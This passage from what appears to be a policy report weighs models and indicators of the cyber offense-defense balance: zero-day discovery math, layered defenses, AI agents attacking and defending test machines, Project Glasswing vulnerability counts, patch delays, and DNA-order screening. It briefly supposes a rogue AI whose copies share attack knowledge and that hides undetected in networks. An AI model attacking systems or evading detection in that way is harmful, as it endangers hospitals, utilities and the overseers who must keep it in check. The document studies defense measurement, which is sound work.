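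Slayton also argues that costs depend heavily on how well an organization manages complicated technology. A Harvard Belfer Center policy brief based on her article attributes most of the attackers' apparent advantage to their relatively simple goals and to poor management by defenders. The advantage shrinks when attackers try to damage machinery rather than steal or block information. Her main case is Stuxnet, an American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. She concludes that it probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and was relatively ineffective.

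If she is right, a balance measured in one organization may not hold in another that runs the same software. Everyday cybercrime would also be a poor guide to an attempt to seize control of a government, which is a much more complicated goal. But complicated operations are hard to manage partly because skill is scarce, and AI could supply that skill to attackers as well as defenders. The balance for a network could therefore change a great deal even if the network itself stayed the same.

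Even the costs are very uncertain. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions that his earlier work found estimates of cyberattack costs that differed by six orders of magnitude. If a defender spends $1 million and an attack might cost anything from $1,000 to $1 billion, the ratio of defense spending to attack cost is between 0.001 and 1,000. Some of that spread presumably comes from real differences between operations, but then a project would learn very little from an average about the few attacks that could be catastrophic.

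### When more spending helps attackers, and when it helps defenders

AI may let both attackers and defenders do much more of what they already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe study how the offense-defense balance changes when both sides increase their efforts. One of their models concerns *zero days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not.

The model starts with a fixed number of flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, in proportion to its effort, and what one side finds has no connection with what the other finds. The defender repairs every flaw it discovers. The attacker is left with

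usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws that each side finds | Share the defender has missed | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | about 1 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

At first, more effort by both sides helps the attacker, because they are mostly finding different flaws and the attacker's list grows faster than the defender can shorten it. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, fewer and fewer are left for the attacker to discover alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

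The last rows matter most for a catastrophe. When each side has found 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has about one usable flaw on average, which looks like a triumph for the defender. But there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found the single flaw that the defender missed. If one flaw is enough for the attack, the defender has gained almost nothing until it finds the last one. (Many real attacks need several flaws. Stuxnet used four zero days in Windows.)

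Their other main model produces the same pattern for an invasion. Suppose a border has ten points where an attacker could break through, each point has room for one unit of troops, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it destroys. If each army has one unit, the defender has to spread its unit over all ten points, while the attacker sends its whole unit to one point and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, the attacker gets 1.2 units through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through.

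Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a point can hold it. Second, with enough spending, the defender can cover every point. Third, with less spending, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can use. Fourth, the attack succeeds to some degree if it succeeds at any point, and otherwise fails.

Missile defense probably violates the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target and a ship fires two at every incoming missile, 1% of the missiles get past. One missile gets through in an attack of 100, and 100 get through in an attack of 10,000, even though the ship fires 100 times as many interceptors. The ship can't fire an unlimited number of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. More spending on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker. Any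 safeguard that misses a fixed share of attempts behaves similarly, such as a mail filter that lets through one fraudulent message in a thousand.

In the model of software flaws, AI that makes flaws easier to find has the same effect as extra effort by both sides, so it would favor attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect ambiguous, because automated tools might lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, which would help the defenders. To gain the advantage in the long run, defenders would also have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, a condition the simple model leaves out.

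Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws there are, so it is hard to tell which phase the world is in. A report that defenders had repaired ten times as many flaws as last year would fit either phase. Two teams could estimate the total by searching the same software independently. If each found 50 flaws and 25 were on both lists, there would probably be about 100, and each team would have found half. If only 5 were on both lists, the total would be nearer 500. But two teams with similar AI tools would tend to find the same flaws even if many others remained, so the defenders would seem closer to finishing than they were. An attacker with a different method might then find flaws that were on neither list.

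The model also assumes that defenders increase their efforts when attackers do. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that many companies barely invest in security. They cite a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. These companies have been fairly safe because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets, but Murphy and Stone expect AI to make it worthwhile to attack them too. In the example with 100 flaws, if the defender still found only 10 while the attacker went from finding 10 to finding 80, the usable flaws would rise from 9 to 72. Large technology companies might reach the phase that favors defense while the hospitals and water companies that use their products remained in the phase that favors attack.

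### Adding layers

A defender can also put several obstacles in the attacker's way, such as a password, a firewall and software that looks for unusual activity. If each of n layers independently lets through a share p of attempts, an attempt gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. With a attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵃ

If three layers of defense each let through 10% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Twenty attempts a year then give a yearly risk of about 2%. If AI raised the number of attempts to 20,000 and the defender did nothing, at least one success would be practically certain. But three more layers of the same quality would bring the risk back to 2%, because each one cuts successful attempts by a factor of ten.

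*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) uses the same equation to study AI systems creative enough to make every attack different. Lohn finds that a few more defenses, or slightly better ones, can make up for an exponential increase in independent attacks. In one example, ten defenses that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attacks at 0.1%. By the same equation, about 17 more defenses would keep the risk that low against five million attacks. Seventeen more defenses may still be a lot for a company to install, and Lohn acknowledges that each one can slow down work, annoy people or cost money.

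The result depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose a single flaw, perhaps in an operating system that every layer runs on, defeats all of them in 1% of attempts. Twenty attempts then give a risk of about 20% with three layers and 18% with any larger number. Extra layers barely help because the flaw defeats them too. Lohn's equations have no term for such a flaw, so his optimism about layers applies only to defenses that are independent. A project that counted layers would have to check who made them, what software they share and whether the same AI model monitors them.

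The yearly risk also depends on whether the attempts are independent. The 20% figure holds only if each attempt has its own 1% chance of getting around the layers. If there is instead a 1% chance that a fatal flaw exists at all, and every attacker would find it, the shared flaw adds only about 1% to the yearly risk, however many attacks there are. Lohn observes that most large-scale attacks today are correlated in this way. A worm repeats the same trick on a target, so its attempts typically all fail or all succeed. AI could make attacks more varied and therefore closer to independent, which is the worse case.

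Lohn's later models favor the defender less because the attackers learn. In the extreme case, each defense stops an attacker only once, so the attacker needs just two attempts per defense. Three more layers would add six attempts, which is few for an AI that can make thousands. The defender therefore has to catch the attacker during those attempts and repair the damage. In his main example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through unnoticed is just under 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% cuts that chance to about one in a hundred million.

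That sensitivity helps someone building a defense, but it makes the defense's strength hard to measure. If the true detection rate in the example were 4% rather than 5%, the risk would be almost 60%. At 2.5%, a breach would be practically certain. The simpler equation is also sensitive to small errors. If each of the six layers let through 20% of attempts instead of 10%, the risk from 20,000 attempts would be over 70% rather than 2%. A test would therefore have to measure each layer very precisely before anyone could trust the estimate of overall risk.

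Lohn also assumes that the defender repairs everything after catching one attacker, and that attackers don't share what they learn because defenders might be listening. The second assumption is reasonable for rival criminal gangs, but copies of a single rogue AI might have fewer reasons to keep secrets from one another.

### Agents that attack and defend the same machines

The models give little information about how good AI systems currently are at attack and defense, so some researchers have made AI systems compete. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box. In each match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own while trying to break into the other team's. Each team had one AI agent for attack and one for defense, and all the agents ran on Claude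 Sonnet 4. This produced 46 results for each role.

The attacking agents gained access to the opposing computer in 28.3% of cases. The defending agents' success rate depended on how the researchers defined success.

| What counts as a successful defense | Defenders' success rate | Compared with 28.3% for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing at least one flaw | 54.3% | Significantly higher (p = 0.0193) |
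| Repairing a flaw and keeping all services running | 23.9% | No significant difference |
| The same, with no intrusion at any time | 15.2% | No significant difference |

The defenders' lead disappeared once their services had to stay available. In more than half of the cases where an agent repaired a flaw, its team lost some availability during the match, though the repair wasn't always the cause. Requiring availability is sensible because a hospital that takes its records offline to keep out an intruder causes some of the harm the intruder could have caused.

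The lack of a significant difference on the stricter measures doesn't show that attack and defense were equally strong. With only 46 results on each side, the test could have missed a large lead for the attackers. The significant result is also less certain than its p-value suggests. The researchers used a test that treats the results as independent, although both teams in a match worked on the same kind of computer, and one team's repairs could prevent the other's attack. They call this choice conservative, but it would not be if one team's good defense made the other team's attacks less successful.

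The roles weren't equal either. A defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacker started with only a network address. But a defender could repair one flaw and still leave another that the attacker could use. The strictest measure also credited defenders when an attacker was simply too weak to get in. Most often, neither team captured any of the files that counted as trophies, and both kept their services running. The two lead authors work for the company that makes the agents' software, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools.

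The experiment is a limited guide to the world's defenses because it used short matches, practice machines and a model from May 2025. It is more useful as a lesson in measurement. Defenders came out well ahead or somewhat behind in the same set of matches, depending on the definition of success, so a project eager to leave could truthfully report whichever definition suited it. For a certificate, the definition would need to be fixed before anyone ran the test.

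### The direction of change and the level of risk

Because of these difficulties, Lohn's survey of cyber conflict instead examines how AI might affect individual claims about it. He collects nine arguments that attackers have an advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 other claims about the nature of cyber conflict. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, but defenders design the network and can watch everything that happens on it. He concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for there to be a single answer to whether AI will favor attack or defense.

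He also doubts that a single balance is worth seeking. The term can refer to the cost of an attack, the damage it does, the influence a country gains by threatening one, or the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. Whatever the balance is today, governments and companies will want to shift it toward defense, so he thinks it is more useful to know whether and how AI is shifting it. This is also disputed. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain from automation than attackers, while Murphy and Stone expect attacks on poorly defended companies to increase.

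Lohn's advice makes sense for a government deciding which defenses to pay for, because it can fund a tool that helps defenders more than attackers without knowing who is ahead. But a certificate has to show that the risk is below some limit, such as the 0.1% a year in the earlier example, and knowing whether the risk is rising or falling isn't enough to show that. If better defenses cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, it would still be ten times the limit.

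A project could work out the level from the direction of change if it knew the level at some earlier date and had measured every change since. It doesn't know any earlier level, because a record of years without incident is too weak as evidence to establish one. It can directly measure smaller quantities, such as how often a particular AI breaks into a particular kind of system within a month while the system stays in use, but someone would still have to combine these into a total.

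The trend does matter for a certificate that covers ten years. A yearly risk starting at 0.02% and doubling every year would exceed the limit in the fourth year. So a project could reasonably refuse to hand back control while the trend favored attackers, even if the current risk looked acceptable. If the trend favored defenders, someone would still have to estimate the remaining risk before a handover could be justified.

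## Indicators of cyber defense

Computer networks produce more data about attack and defense than most other domains. Security companies publish how long intruders go unnoticed, how many flaws their scanners find and how much victims lose, and some of these series go back more than a decade. A central project could collect them all without waiting for a catastrophe. But most of the data comes from ordinary crime and espionage, and for several measures, the same change could mean that defenses have improved or worsened.

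### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) of Columbia University describe the indicators we should expect to see if the advantage were shifting from attackers to defenders. They group these indicators under threat, vulnerability and consequence.

Threat covers how hard attackers have to work. If defenders are gaining, intruders should have to break in rather than log in with stolen passwords, victims should notice them sooner, and old flaws should stop working, so that attackers need new, more expensive ones. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses in systems. Flaws should become less severe and harder to exploit, and critical infrastructure should rely less on code that its makers no longer update. Consequence covers the harm attacks cause. There should be fewer incidents, smaller losses, fewer deaths, and fewer attacks that spread from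 one victim to thousands. Healey and Jain admit that much of the data has problems, so they trust a trend more when several organizations with different data report it.

Their main findings rely on four security companies: Mandiant (which belongs to Google), Veracode, Cobalt and Cyentia.

| Group | Indicator | Change | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Time until victims detect and eject an intruder | Over 400 days in 2011, about a dozen by 2025 | Mandiant |
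| Vulnerability | Applications free of the most critical kinds of web flaw | 32% in 2020, 52% in 2025 | Veracode |
| Vulnerability | Median time to fix a serious flaw found by hired testers | 112 days in 2017, 37 days more recently | Cobalt |
| Consequence | Incidents that companies report each quarter | 6.5 times as many as in 2008 | Cyentia |
| Consequence | Median loss per incident | 15 times as high as in 2008 | Cyentia |

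So the damage grew even though attackers seemed to face quicker defenders and cleaner software. Even relative to the victims' revenue, median losses rose nearly eightfold. (The article also gives the rise in incidents as 650%, which would mean 7.5 times as many.) Some measures of harm did improve. Ransomware gangs took in 35% less money in 2024 because fewer victims paid, although the number of victims was at or near a record. Healey and Jain found no solid data on deaths, which they consider the most critical indicator.

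They suggest that tougher defenses drive out the weakest attackers and leave the most dangerous ones. Other explanations fit the same figures. Companies have moved more of their work onto computers since 2008, so a break-in can stop more of it, and they may now report incidents they would once have kept secret. Attackers may also try more often. If attempts rose tenfold while each one became a third less likely to succeed, incidents would still rise by a factor of almost 7, even though defenses had improved.

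A fall in incidents would be just as ambiguous. In Brookings' *How do we know when cyber defenses are working?*, cybersecurity policy professor Josephine Wolff illustrates the problem with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Microsoft counted 22 successful destructive cyberattacks in Ukraine in the first week of the war and fewer than ten in each of the following weeks of March and April, although Russia seemed to be making more attempts. Ukrainian officials credited their defenses, but outsiders could not tell whether Russia was failing or keeping its best tools in reserve. Wolff wants defenders to publish more about the attacks they stop, including how many machines the intruders reached and how much data they could have destroyed. This would help estimate the sum of yearly risks, which requires separate figures for the number of attempts and the chance of success, while a count of incidents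 gives only their product.

Healey and Jain planned an annual report, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared. Some of the series they used have newer values, including two threat indicators, one of which worsened while the other improved. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. Over the same year, the share of victims who first noticed the intrusion themselves, rather than hearing about it from outsiders, rose from 43% to 52%.

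These medians include only the intrusions that somebody eventually found, so an AI that hid in a network and was never noticed wouldn't change them. Quick detection also helps only if the attacker needs longer than that to do the damage. Some criminal groups specialize in breaking into networks and then pass their access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so a victim who notices such an intrusion within two weeks could still be much too late.

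Healey (2024) had set out the thinking behind the framework a year earlier, in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*. He accepts that nobody can count incidents exactly, because too many go undetected, but argues that the direction and size of a trend matter far more. A central banker who knows that inflation is high and rising doesn't need to know whether it is 7.6% or 7.8%. That is reasonable for a government choosing between policies, but a certificate also needs the level of risk. Healey also expects better defenses to have little effect on the operations of hostile states, which are persistent and capable. If so, his indicators of general defense could improve greatly while the attackers best able to cause a catastrophe carried on as before.

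By July 2026 Healey was less optimistic. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) argues that AI may soon bring back a time when widespread software flaws, rather than intruders who deceived their way in, caused most incidents. He recalls January 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm crippled much of the internet and the investment bank where he worked cut itself off for a week to patch the flaw. If he is right, a decline in the number of employees who fall for tricks would offer little reassurance.

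### Time to exploit

*Time to exploit* is the time between public disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack. Google measures it from the release of a fix, so its figure is negative when attackers strike before then. Google's average fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 days in 2023. It then fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

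Healey and Jain count the fall to 5 days as a good sign. Perhaps companies were installing patches faster, so attackers had less time to exploit flaws. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* treats the same fall as worrying and concludes from Google's data that attackers are getting much better at finding flaws, which could be true even if companies were also patching faster.

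The average can also fall without anyone speeding up, because it mixes flaws that attackers used before a patch existed (zero-days) with flaws they first used afterwards. Google found that attackers had used 138 of the flaws disclosed in 2023, 97 of them before a patch was available. Suppose that attackers always first use zero-days 10 days before the patch and other flaws 30 days after it. The average is then 6 days if 60% of the flaws are zero-days, 2 days if 70% are, and −2 days if 80% are. Healey and Jain report that the share of zero-days did rise, from about 62% in 2020 to 70% in 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* mentions that this could be due to better detection, in which case the indicator would have worsened because defenders got better at noticing attacks.

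To find out whether defenders are putting attackers under pressure, one would need to know how fast they install patches. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive the patch every T days. The share still vulnerable when attackers start, t days after the patch, is

share still vulnerable = 2^(−t/T)

If T was 63 days in 2018, attackers who started after 63 days had already lost half of their targets. If they start after 5 days and defenders have not sped up, about 95% of the targets are left. Defenders would have to install patches almost 13 times as fast to keep the share at half. Cobalt's figures fell from 112 days to 37 over a similar period, only a threefold improvement. The comparison is rough because those figures cover flaws found by testing at companies that pay for it. Still, it suggests that defenders could be more exposed even if Healey and Jain are right about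 why attackers hurry. Once the average is negative, installing patches faster can't protect the first victims, because no patch exists yet when they are attacked.

The price of a new flaw would also be a useful indicator. If defenders are closing flaws quickly, the price should rise and each new flaw should produce fewer victims before it stops working. If AI is making flaws easy to find, the price should fall and attackers should use more flaws in total. In the figures that Healey and Jain cite, prices had risen and the number of flaws in use had been fairly steady since 2017. This supports their explanation for the years up to 2023, but the figures predate the AI models that now find thousands of flaws.

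A separate data set, the Zero Day Clock, appears to show an even larger change. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* quotes medians of 771 days for 2018, 84 days for 2021, 6 days for 2023 and 4 hours for 2024, and calls the decline a collapse. The 2018 value is 12 times Google's, although the two nearly agree for 2023. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that the project doesn't define its terms clearly and that almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. If someone started such a list in 2021, a flaw that criminals had been using since 2018 could appear to have gone unused for three years.

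Recent years have the opposite problem, as the security vendor StackHawk (2026) points out. Nobody can yet count a flaw disclosed this spring that attackers first use in 2029, so recent averages are too low. They can even turn negative if attackers use some flaws before disclosure, although StackHawk thinks the missing attacks can only pull an average toward zero. Suppose attackers use three flaws 10 days before disclosure, one 5 days after and one 300 days after. The full average is 55 days, but until the last attack happens, the average is about −6 days.

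### From a discovered flaw to a protected machine

The most detailed public record of how software flaws get fixed comes from Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic started in April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to find flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than on how quickly they could find them, as it had before.

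In the open-source part of the project, the model first produces a candidate, which may not be a real flaw. One of six outside security firms then usually tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, a private report goes to the code's maintainers, who are often volunteers. They write and release a patch, which each user then has to install. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, to give users time to update.

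One flaw was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge certificates and run a perfect-looking copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched the library, but the patch protects a device only once its owner or manufacturer installs it.

The counts fall sharply from one stage to the next. The table combines Anthropic's update, the disclosure figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in May (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), and Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, last updated on November 2.

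| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Machines with the patch installed | No count | No count |

(Another figure from May, 75 patches for 530 reports, covers only flaws of high or critical severity.) The number of patched flaws rose more than sixfold in under six months, while the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. Someone could truthfully cite the patches to show that defense was improving, or the backlog to show that it was getting worse. Neither figure includes flaws that have not yet been reported. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 of the reports had been through their review. Some of the other confirmed flaws will be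 duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it has not reported many others because it lacks the capacity. The remaining 3,225 reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms.

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. The 90-day period had only just begun for many reports, Anthropic was probably missing some patches that maintainers released without an announcement, and the maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down. By November, the 90 days were over for every report sent before May 22. Even if all 629 known patches were for those 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch after more than five months. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026) and may still be missing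 patches. But the program's recent start can no longer explain most of the gap.

The well-known security writer Bruce Schneier had doubts early on. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, suspected that something was wrong with the data, and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details.

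Anthropic's public ledger addresses part of this complaint. For each flaw Anthropic has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's description. Once Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. Until then, the hash doesn't prove that the finding is real or serious. Overloaded maintainers could explain much of what Schneier found strange.

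Some discrepancies remain. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but anyone could have repeated his count. He also found that, of the flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. People using AI to decide which flaws threatened the world's safety would need to know whose ratings were more accurate, and maintainers may have their own reasons to play down flaws in their code.

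### How many flaws are left

None of these counts measures how safe the software is, because nobody knows how many flaws it originally had. Fixing 271 flaws would remove 90% of them if the program had 300, but less than 3% if it had 10,000.

The number of flaws found in software can depend heavily on which model searches for them, as tests on the browser Firefox show. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high in severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025. Soon afterwards, Mozilla tested a later model, Mythos Preview, and found and fixed 271 flaws in a later version of the browser. If most of these were already there during the first search, Opus found less than a tenth of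 what Mythos Preview could find. It is also not known how many flaws a still better model would find.

A search that finds nothing is ambiguous for the same reason. Garrity mentions that only one of the five findings Mythos reported in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, turned out to be a security flaw. Curl's maintainers may have already found nearly all the flaws, or Mythos may have been unable to recognize the rest.

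The overlap between independent searches, as in the earlier example of two teams, gives a better idea of the total number of flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) studied 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. It examined the "collision rate", the share of flaws that other people independently discover and disclose within a given time. Collisions are already happening in Project Glasswing, where Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A rising collision rate could mean that flaws were running out, or only that more people were searching with similar AI models.

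Another indicator is how long flaws survive in code before anyone fixes them. Alexopoulos (2022) argues that search effort distorts this measure less than it distorts others. If defenders had fixed nearly all the old flaws, a stronger model searching the same program should find mostly mistakes in recently written code. If it still found hundreds of ten-year-old flaws, the earlier searches had missed a lot. A certificate could require such a repeat search, with a model that the software's makers had never used, though this would not show what the next model could find.

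### Organizations that patch slowly

A patch protects nobody until people install it, and many organizations take months. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* estimates that most enterprises need about five months to halve the number of known weaknesses in their systems. Empirical Security sells this kind of measurement, and enterprises may well fix their most dangerous weaknesses faster. Still, attackers are much quicker. StackHawk reports that when attackers first used a flaw in Google's data after a patch was available, they did so within a day in 12% of cases, within a week in 29% and within a month in 56%. At a half-life of five months, an enterprise would still have 97% of its weaknesses after a week and 87% after a month.

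The average time to fix a flaw can hide unfixed flaws, because it usually includes only those that somebody has fixed. If a company fixes 50 flaws in two days each and never fixes another 50, its average is two days. The average in Anthropic's update may have this problem. Serious flaws found by Mythos reportedly take two weeks to patch on average, but at that point maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it describes the most responsive maintainers or the easiest flaws.

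An average over many organizations can also mislead by hiding the slowest ones. Suppose 900 companies install a patch after 5 days and another 100 after 300 days. If the fast companies cut their time to 2 days, the median falls from 5 days to 2 and the mean from about 35 to 32, although the 100 slow companies are no faster. If those 100 include the region's hospitals and water suppliers, the region is as easy to cripple as before.

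The gap in cyber risk between large and small companies seems to have widened over the past two decades. According to the Cyentia data that Healey and Jain cite, companies with more than $1 billion in revenue are a third less likely to suffer an incident than they were in 2008, while small businesses are twice as likely. Large companies can hire security staff and buy good tools, but many others are below what Healey and Jain call the "cyber poverty line". Murphy and Stone's worry about companies that barely invest in security therefore applies to far more organizations than those in the news.

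Google's count of flaws exploited before a patch was available excludes technologies that have reached the end of their life, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post by a manager of Google's online security community. The makers of these products no longer release updates, so flaws in them are effectively never patched. A factory that still runs such a product is permanently exposed, but this would not affect the count.

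The share of essential organizations still vulnerable 7, 30 and 90 days after a patch is released would be more useful for a handover decision than any average. A project would have to report it separately for hospitals, power companies and other sectors, and count unsupported products as vulnerable. It could collect some of this data by scanning the internet, since many systems reveal which version they run. Systems that scans can't reach directly would require inspections, and the organizations that patch slowly are probably the least likely to know what they have installed.

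### Attacks on practice networks

Counts of flaws and patches don't show whether an attacker could get through a whole network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studies this with "cyber ranges", which are simulations of multi-step attacks. In its May update, Anthropic cited AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges from start to finish. According to a commentary on longform.social, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that in early 2026 the best model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best model eighteen months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65.

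These results show that AI attackers have become much more capable. How much they show about defense depends on whether anyone was defending the simulated network, which Anthropic's summary leaves out. If nobody was, an AI could attack without hiding its activity and try again after every mistake. In a well-run company, someone might notice that activity and shut off the AI's access partway through the attack. But many real organizations have nobody watching at night, and for them an undefended simulation may be fairly realistic.

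A project could learn more by running the same attack on the same network with and without defenders. If the AI succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts when nobody intervened and in 3 of 100 when a typical hospital's security staff were on duty, the difference would be a direct measure of what the staff contributed. At £65 an attempt, large trials would be cheap on the attacking side. By the rule for quiet records, 3,000 attempts without a success would put the chance of success below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, and they would cost less than £200,000. (Paying human defenders to sit through 3,000 attacks would cost far more, so in practice the defenders would have to be largely automated.)

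That bound would hold only for the model and network in the trial. A newer model could invalidate it within months, and a hospital that volunteered would probably have better staff than average. The designers would also have to include organizations that run old software and are slow to patch it, because a rogue AI could choose its targets.

### Whether AI will favor defenders

The optimistic case is that AI suits defense better than attack. Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *Deception and Detection* that AI models are very good at the pattern recognition defenders need but struggle with the creative deception attackers need. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* adds that models improve with more data, and security companies get enormous amounts of it from their clients' networks. The benefit would be greatest for the largest organizations, which have the most to lose.

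The weak point is the claim about deception. It is plausible for a spy who must stay in a foreign ministry's network for a year without raising suspicion. It matters less for an attack through an unpatched flaw, which doesn't necessarily require deceiving anyone. If AI brings back the era of SQL Slammer, as Healey expects, attackers will depend less on deception, the skill Maschmeyer thinks AI lacks. Evidence from real attacks can't settle this yet. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organizational failures.

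Anthropic is optimistic for a different reason. It expects developers eventually to use models like Mythos to remove flaws before they release their software, which would leave far less to patch. There is some evidence that AI can speed up repairs when the people who find a flaw also control the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for companies to search their own code, companies used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Between May and November, maintainers of open-source software patched about 3 a day of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. The two groups of flaws may differ a lot in difficulty, but a company that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it without first persuading an overworked volunteer to read a report.

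Even these optimists expect a dangerous period first. Anthropic warns of a period when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. The Irregular Warfare Initiative expects attackers to benefit while defenders delay adopting AI, partly because security has become bureaucratic and focused on compliance. They therefore disagree less than it may seem with people who believe patching will stay slow. The main uncertainty is how long the period will last. AI can write a patch in minutes, but a hospital may still have to test it, schedule a time to switch off its machines, and replace equipment whose maker has gone out of business. Falling backlogs among open-source maintainers would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed for hospitals.

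Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, doubts that defenders can rely on beating attackers. It thinks defenders have kept up for thirty years because each new method of attack left a gap small enough to close, and that AI may open gaps too fast. A cautious project would therefore want indicators that don't depend on keeping intruders out. One would be the share of water suppliers that could keep the water running by hand for a month while someone else controlled every computer in the building.

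## Indicators of biological defense

A water supplier can switch to manual pumps after a cyberattack and repair its computers later. An engineered outbreak gives people less time to respond, because the pathogen copies itself and the damage grows until something slows the spread. Defenders have several chances to interrupt the outbreak, and each has its own indicator.

| Stage of an outbreak | Indicator |
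|---|---|
| Someone tries to buy dangerous genetic material | Share of DNA orders that suppliers screen, and share of dangerous orders that they catch |
| Someone tries to make a pathogen from it | How often people with AI succeed at the laboratory work |
| The pathogen spreads before anyone knows about it | Share of the population infected when somebody raises the alarm |
| People protect themselves | Days of protective equipment in stock, and clean air per person in shared rooms |
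| Medicine catches up | Days until a vaccine or drug reaches most people |

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that make any sequence a customer sends. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If one matches, they check who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to make it. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA and screens its orders, calls screening largely an honor system in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He points out that a supplier that skips the checks may win the sale.

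The success of screening depends on coverage (the share of orders that suppliers screen) and performance (the share of dangerous orders that they catch). Coverage looks fairly good, because the members of the main industry consortium, who have agreed to screen, produce an estimated 80% of the world's synthetic DNA.

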